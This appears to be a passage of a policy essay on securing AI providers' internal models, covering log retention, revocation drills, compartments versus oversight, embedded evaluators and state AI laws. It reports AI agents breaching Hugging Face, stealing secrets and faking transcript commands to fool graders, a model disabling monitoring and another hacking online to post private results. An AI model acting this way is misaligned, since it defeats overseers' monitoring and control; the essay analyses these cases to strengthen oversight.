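Seven days is far too short a time to keep logs. Anthropic's earliest incidents went unnoticed for about three months, and Microsoft never determined when Storm-0558 took its signing key. Keeping basic records for longer costs little. If a provider logs a million accesses a day at 200 bytes each, a year of records takes about 73 GB. The full text of prompts and answers takes much more space and is more sensitive, so the provider may want to delete it sooner.

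The intruder also mustn't be able to change the log. In the Hugging Face breach, agents tried to disguise their actions because they thought the scoring system would read their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated showed at least one false command, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two findings may concern different records, but either way a provider should compare an agent's transcript with network and key-management logs that the agent can't write to.

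### Practising against a clock

A provider should find out how quickly it can revoke a credential before it has to do so in an emergency. It can declare a harmless credential stolen and have a tester try it on every service once a minute until all of them refuse it. The tester should also use the credential to create temporary tokens at the start, because these may still work after the original stops.

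On July 19, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. OpenAI's timeline lists the theft of the 956 secrets at 14:43, so OpenAI would have had to act within two hours and 40 minutes of the alert to protect them. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37.

OpenAI now has software that searches agents' reasoning for signs of dangerous behaviour. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes, and expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. If OpenAI had met both targets on July 19, the tests would have stopped by about 13:03. OpenAI also says the software would have caught the agents more than a day before they breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but an attack is easier to detect after studying it.

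On June 27, the responders found the message board and decided that the test could continue, so responding faster wouldn't have helped. Responders don't practise making that decision in a drill where everyone knows the credential is stolen. Some drills should begin with an ambiguous alert and no advance warning, and the person on call should have the authority to stop a test without asking a manager. Stopping a test by mistake usually wastes a few hours of computing.

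## Keeping oversight across compartments

Compartments hide information from security staff, safety researchers and honest colleagues as well as from thieves. This makes an alert less likely to reach someone who can tell what it means, so a provider that divides its secrets well may find some thefts, accidents and misconduct harder to notice.

### What division can hide

Some attacks become visible only when somebody combines the logs. Suppose each of ten compartments normally records about 100 file downloads a day, give or take 10, and an intruder downloads ten extra files from each. Chance alone produces at least 110 downloads in any one compartment on about one day in six, so the extra files are easy to miss there. Across all ten compartments, the normal total is 1,000, give or take about 32, because the variations partly cancel out. The intruder raises that total to about 1,100, which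 chance alone would reach on about one day in 1,300. This assumes that the compartments vary independently, but a company-wide deadline could raise all ten counts at once.

Compartmentalisation can also leave a dangerous model known to only one team. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists kinds of model that companies use only internally, including versions without safeguards and versions deliberately trained to misbehave. It warns that a variant made for a small safety project may never be evaluated. If that project has its own compartment, everyone outside it might be unaware that the model exists.

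A safety finding can get stuck in one compartment in the same way. Suppose one team discovers that a model running out of time switches off monitoring software, while a team in another compartment is about to deploy a fine-tuned version of the same model to write code. The second team doesn't know there is a finding to ask about, and the first doesn't know whom to warn. OpenAI at first missed a checkpoint even when staff were looking for models related to those that had attacked Hugging Face.

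Misconduct is harder to notice when fewer people see the work. If 40 colleagues see a falsified test result and each has an independent 5% chance of spotting it, the chance that at least one does is about 87%. With four colleagues, it is about 19%. The real difference is probably smaller, because people in a large group often assume that somebody else has checked.

The culprit might also be a model. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes how a model that writes research code could change a few numbers or bury an inconvenient result. A researcher on another team might catch this by rerunning the experiment, unless the compartment boundary keeps them from seeing the experiment at all.

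### Overseers as targets

If a provider lets a few trusted overseers see everything, an intruder who takes over one of their accounts can see everything too, which is what compartments are meant to prevent. The intruder may also be harder to detect, because overseers have good reasons to open unfamiliar files across compartments.

Giving outsiders access adds to the risk. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through access that Anthropic had given a contractor. The group got in on the day Anthropic launched a programme to give the model to selected users. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish discuss the 2024 Mistral leak, in which an employee of a company that had received the model reportedly leaked it. Mistral had shared the model for product development, but an auditor with a copy of the weights could leak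 them just as easily.

### What the intelligence agencies learned

US intelligence agencies have tried both sharing more information and sharing less. The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report on the September 2001 attacks described how agencies failed to pass information to one another. In January 2000 the CIA tracked Khalid al-Mihdhar, an al-Qaeda member, to a meeting in Malaysia that Nawaf al-Hazmi also attended. The CIA knew that Mihdhar had a US visa and learned in March that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. Nobody put either man on the watchlist until August 2001.

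In June 2001, FBI agents investigating an earlier al-Qaeda bombing met a CIA analyst who knew that Khalid al-Mihdhar had a US visa. He didn't mention it because he believed he wasn't authorised to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. An FBI analyst at the meeting assumed he would volunteer anything he knew. When the FBI finally began to look for Mihdhar, confusion about the rules separating intelligence from criminal cases kept experienced criminal investigators out of the search. Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi were both on the plane that hit the Pentagon. The 9/11 Commission thought a different approach with more resources might have found them, but said nobody could know whether this would have stopped the plot.

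The Commission blamed incentives as well as rules. Officials risked punishment for sharing too much, got little reward for sharing, and faced no penalty for keeping too much secret. It recommended that agencies write each report first in its most shareable form. A reader who needed more could ask for the details, and the network would record the request. This resembles mediated transfer, except that the reader knows there is more to ask for. A provider loses this benefit if it keeps a compartment's existence secret.

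Wider sharing also exposed more material to insiders who might leak it. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of documents, including about 250,000 State Department cables available on a shared military network. The State Department disconnected its cable database from that network, and the Defense Department restricted the use of removable drives. In October 2011 President Obama issued an executive order requiring agencies to set up programmes to detect insider threats while continuing to share information responsibly.

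Less than two years later, Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a system administrator, took a huge number of files from the National Security Agency (NSA). The agency responded by restricting administrators' access and requiring two people for some tasks. But in 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general found that the NSA had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access or fully introduced the technology to monitor them. A House committee concluded the same year that the intelligence agencies had still not done enough to prevent another large leak.

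Snowden's leak also exposed a secret programme that collected Americans' phone records in bulk. A secret court had repeatedly approved the programme for years, but in 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, concluded by three votes to two that it lacked a proper legal basis. Overseers with full access can therefore miss or accept a problem that others would object to, which is a reason to have more than one kind of overseer.

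An AI provider differs from the intelligence agencies in ways that should make sharing between teams easier and outside oversight harder. One chief executive can order two teams to share information, whereas the CIA and the FBI had separate chiefs and worked under different laws. An intelligence agency answers to inspectors general, courts and congressional committees with legal powers, while most people who oversee an AI provider have only the access it agrees to give them.

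Another difference is that the FBI needed the facts the CIA was protecting, while someone checking whether a model is safe rarely needs a copy of its weights. A provider can therefore restrict access to weights much more tightly than access to information about how its models behave. It doesn't have this advantage with algorithmic insights or hazardous test questions, which someone can take just by reading them.

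### Five reviewers

In the earlier example of a provider with ten compartments, the shared control plane had a 2% chance of compromise in a year. Suppose the provider now appoints five reviewers who can each read everything, and each has an independent 1% chance of compromise. The chance that an attacker gets into at least one reviewer's account is:

1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 4.9%

The chance of total exposure, through either the reviewers or the control plane, rises from 2% to 6.8%, and the reviewers become the provider's largest weakness.

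If two reviewers must approve each access, the attacker needs to compromise at least two of them:

1 − 0.99^5 − 5 × 0.01 × 0.99^4 ≈ 0.1%

The combined chance of total exposure is then about 2.1%, barely more than it would be without reviewers. This assumes that nobody can bypass the approval software and that reviewers read the requests.

The drawback is that a reviewer who suspects misconduct can no longer investigate it alone. Suppose each of five reviewers has an independent 20% chance of siding with a manager who wants to prevent an inquiry. If any one reviewer can investigate alone, the manager needs all five on side, and the chance of that is 0.03%. If two have to agree, the manager needs only four, and the chance rises to about 0.7%. Both figures are small because they assume that the reviewers decide independently. If the manager hired all five and sets their pay, the true figure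 could be closer to 20% under either rule.

Delay matters most during an attack. A sensible compromise is to let any reviewer see the records of who accessed what, and require a second approval only for the contents. In an emergency, one reviewer could open the contents immediately, which would automatically alert the other four and a board member. An intruder could abuse this exception, but would trigger the same alert.

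Another option is to give each reviewer access to only some of the compartments. If each of the five reviewers reads four of the ten compartments, the provider can arrange the assignments so that every compartment has two reviewers and 30 of the 45 possible pairs of compartments have a reviewer who can see both. An attacker who compromises one reviewer then gets access to four compartments instead of all ten. For the other 15 pairs, two reviewers would have to compare notes, so an attack across those compartments would take longer to recognise.

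### Comparing ways to oversee

Giving reviewers broad access is only one way to oversee work across compartments. The designs in this table differ in what they reveal and in who can obstruct them.

| Design | What it reveals | Who can block it | What its compromise exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central logs of metadata | Who opened what and when, and how much data moved | Administrators who can stop or alter the logging | A map of projects and working habits, but no contents |
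| Read access without export | The contents themselves | Whoever grants the accounts | Anything a person can read or photograph on a screen |
| Safety staff in every compartment | The contents, and what colleagues say and do | Managers who choose, pay and dismiss the staff | One compartment, or all of them if one person belongs to all |
| Audits inside the provider's secure facilities | Whatever the agreed scope covers | The provider, through the scope and redactions | What the auditors saw, and any notes they kept |
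| Protected reporting to a board or regulator | What employees already know or suspect | Managers who frighten employees into silence | The reports, and the names of the people who made them |

*Metadata* is information about an event, such as its time and the account involved, but not its contents. Central logs of metadata would reveal an intruder who took ten files from each compartment. They wouldn't reveal that a researcher had falsified a result, because opening and saving a file produces the same metadata whether the numbers in it are true or false.

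A central register of models would fill part of this gap. For each model, it would list the other models that share its weights, the safeguards it lacks and the internal systems it can reach. When a team finds a fault in one model, software could warn the owners of all related models without revealing what any of the teams is working on. The register has to be detailed to work. *Closing the AI Security Gap* praises Anthropic for publishing an inventory in its February 2026 risk report, but notes that it appears to group every version of Claude Opus 4.6 together. A reader of such an entry couldn't tell whether it included a version without safeguards. A thief who stole a more detailed register would learn which models to target, so the register needs protection too.

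Letting reviewers read data without exporting it protects model weights much better than test answers. Volkov and colleagues propose laptops that have no USB ports or printer connection and do little except open a secure link to the company's research system. If a dishonest reviewer photographed the screen once a second, and each screen showed 2,000 characters of a one-terabyte model written in hexadecimal, copying the whole model would take about 32 years. The answers to a 200-question multiple-choice test would fit on one screen, so the reviewer could copy them with a single photograph.

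Safety staff who work inside a compartment notice things that no log records, such as a team that has quietly stopped running a test. The provider should probably assign different people to different compartments, and have them meet regularly to compare findings. An attacker who compromises one of them then gets into only one compartment. If the safety staff report to the head of the project they are watching, though, they may pass on very little of what they learn. They need a separate manager who can take a disagreement to the board.

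Volkov and colleagues suggest that outside auditors work in secure reading rooms like those governments use for classified documents. Visitors hand in their phones, work with full access inside, and leave without copies. Volkov and colleagues argue that only letting auditors send prompts to the model from outside is too restrictive for a good audit. Almost all work on a model's internals, for example, requires more than its replies. They describe the proposal as an opinion piece and haven't measured how much productivity auditors would lose. The loss might be 20% or 90%, and a provider could find out only by trying it.

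### Reporting misconduct

Employees can reveal things that no auditor thought to ask about, if they feel safe doing so. California's AI safety law, SB 53, requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and forbids punishing them for using it. But these protections cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds a problem while fixing a storage system might not qualify, although other whistleblower laws may protect them. Compartments make this limit a bigger problem, because the few people who see a project may not include anyone with a safety job.

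A company also has legitimate reasons to restrict what its staff tell outsiders, and these restrictions can be hard to distinguish from attempts to silence staff. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account, and the public cannot tell which side is right. Either way, employees who read the news may decide that talking to an evaluator is risky.

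A good reporting channel would let an employee send restricted material directly to someone who already has permission to see it, so that the employee doesn't have to choose between staying silent and leaking. That person should be outside the employee's chain of command and able to inspect the compartment without asking its manager. Otherwise, a board member who receives a report can only check it by asking the manager it accuses. The channel also needs its own keys and administrators, since an intruder or a vindictive executive would want the names of the employees who used it.

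### Secrecy and security around internal models

People who worry about internal models disagree about which danger is more urgent, and some mainly fear secrecy. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards have to cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. Transformer uses an analogy from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, comparing internal models to an aircraft that crashes on a test flight and kills people who weren't passengers. The public never had access to the models that attacked Hugging Face, so it had no chance to object to how OpenAI used them.

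Transformer also describes an unreleased OpenAI model that ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub. OpenAI appears to have disclosed the incident at least ten weeks later, two months after publicly celebrating the model's mathematics. Although no law required it to, OpenAI withdrew the model and improved its safeguards before using it again. This is reassuring for people who fear secrecy, but it also illustrates their concern, because the company could equally have told nobody.

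Testing a finished model just before release doesn't deal with this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. An outsider can't check that by sending prompts. Apollo Research hopes to provide embedded evaluators to AI companies, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument seems right.

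Others put security first, because a stolen internal model may have no safeguards and a state that steals one gets its abilities before defenders do. *Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that leading AI companies are at roughly SL3, which is not designed to stop states, though it offers little direct evidence for this. It recommends that they protect their riskiest internal models against at least the fourth of RAND's five levels of attacker capacity.

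These two positions are compatible, and some writers hold both. *Closing the AI Security Gap* objects that internal models get little or no outside scrutiny, and asks companies to report publicly on their progress in improving security. Volkov and colleagues want to prevent leaks so that auditors can have deeper access. The two aims conflict mainly over insights, because the details that would best show how fast a company's models are improving may also be the ones a rival would most like to steal.

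### Embedded evaluators

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to bring independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. These *embedded evaluators* work on the company's premises and equipment, with far more access than outside testers. By late November both companies had started bringing them in, on very different terms.

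Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun to get "employee-like access". Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the six-person team has company computers, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Employees can talk to the team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

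OpenAI announced its embedded assessment programme on November 16. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce agrees that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

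| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| What the evaluators can examine | Most of what Anthropic's own risk assessors can | Agreed claims about particular models and periods | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and records of earlier runs |
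| What the company can withhold | Customer data, privileged information and architecture | Information whose release it considers impractical, insecure or a risk to its intellectual property | Anything beyond the agreed access |
| Limits on publication | Redactions in narrow categories, but no veto | Redactions, and special rules for what employees say | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models |

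OpenAI's terms for evaluators are weakest on letting them learn about problems from staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo Research's evaluators must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but isn't on an approved list. The evaluators can ask to speak to more people, but an employee with a complaint about their manager can't approach them in confidence. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

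Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of the evaluators' work as essential. The right is valuable because readers who know OpenAI withheld something can at least ask why.

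Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about it. This is a serious gap, since the public knows least about these models. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee has authority, but it belongs to the organisation that controls OpenAI, so giving a regulator the same findings would be better.

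Anthropic's terms are considerably better, but they don't guarantee that the public can check the results. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* cites a Reuters report that both companies first sought significant control over what evaluators published because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic can now require redactions but not block a report, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other evaluators start with less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, still needs Anthropic's approval.

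METR's earlier work for Anthropic shows how redaction can leave an overseer well informed while keeping evidence from everyone else. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepting that this made the work harder to check. He argued that publishing the details would show rivals how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. He also said the assessment was separate from the September pledge and had begun well before it.

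His argument is plausible, but a company could use it to hide almost anything embarrassing about its research. This doesn't have to be a problem in every assessment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which says that, except where noted, the redacted material included nothing important to its conclusions.

Private access has already changed what outsiders conclude. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report using non-public material and concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed one of the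 company's early-warning thresholds, though neither review could force Anthropic to act.

Embedded evaluators also give an attacker more to target. If each member of METR's team has the 1% chance of compromise assumed for the five reviewers, an attacker has a 5.9% chance of getting into at least one of the six accounts. METR will also be working inside OpenAI, so a breach of notes kept in METR's own offices could expose two rival companies at once. Using each company's own computers, and keeping the notes on them, reduces this risk, but it also gives the company control of the machines on which evaluators write their criticism of it.

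Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. But those examiners work for regulators, and a bank can't replace them if it dislikes their findings. AI companies pick their evaluators and sometimes pay them. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. Anthropic will fund its other embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that companies shouldn't use evaluators with other significant business ties to them.

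Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these arrangements may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Influence is the hardest of these for outsiders to check. None of the published terms gives an evaluator the power to stop a training run or a deployment.

### What the law requires

The White House accord of September 2026, in which the leading companies agreed to work with independent auditors, is voluntary. The first state requirement for audits, in Illinois's SB 315, starts in January 2028. Outside auditors will have to check whether companies are following their own safety plans but, according to Transformer, not whether the plans are any good. A company could pass with weak compartments, or with compartments so strict that its safety staff see nothing, as long as its plan described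 them accurately.

This kind of audit can still be useful. If the plan says that two people approve every access to the weights, an auditor can compare the approval records with the key-management logs. A company that wants a meaningful audit should therefore make specific promises in its plan, such as how many accounts can read each model and how quickly a safety finding must reach the teams that use related models. However, companies have an incentive to keep their promises vague, because vague promises make the audit easier to pass.

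California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months. It was the only one of the three state laws in force when Transformer wrote in July 2026. The reports go privately to a state emergency office, where a single adviser reviews them, and the law sets no minimum standard for their contents. Lawmakers dropped a plan to publish the reports after companies objected. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in 2027, has nearly identical wording on internal use, but it lets a state regulator issue further rules, which could specify what companies must report. One legal expert thought none of the three laws would have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face.

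Courts may provide access sooner. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court can order a company to hand over internal messages and logs that it would not show an evaluator. But a lawsuit examines past events and can take years, and OpenAI can settle before any documents become public.
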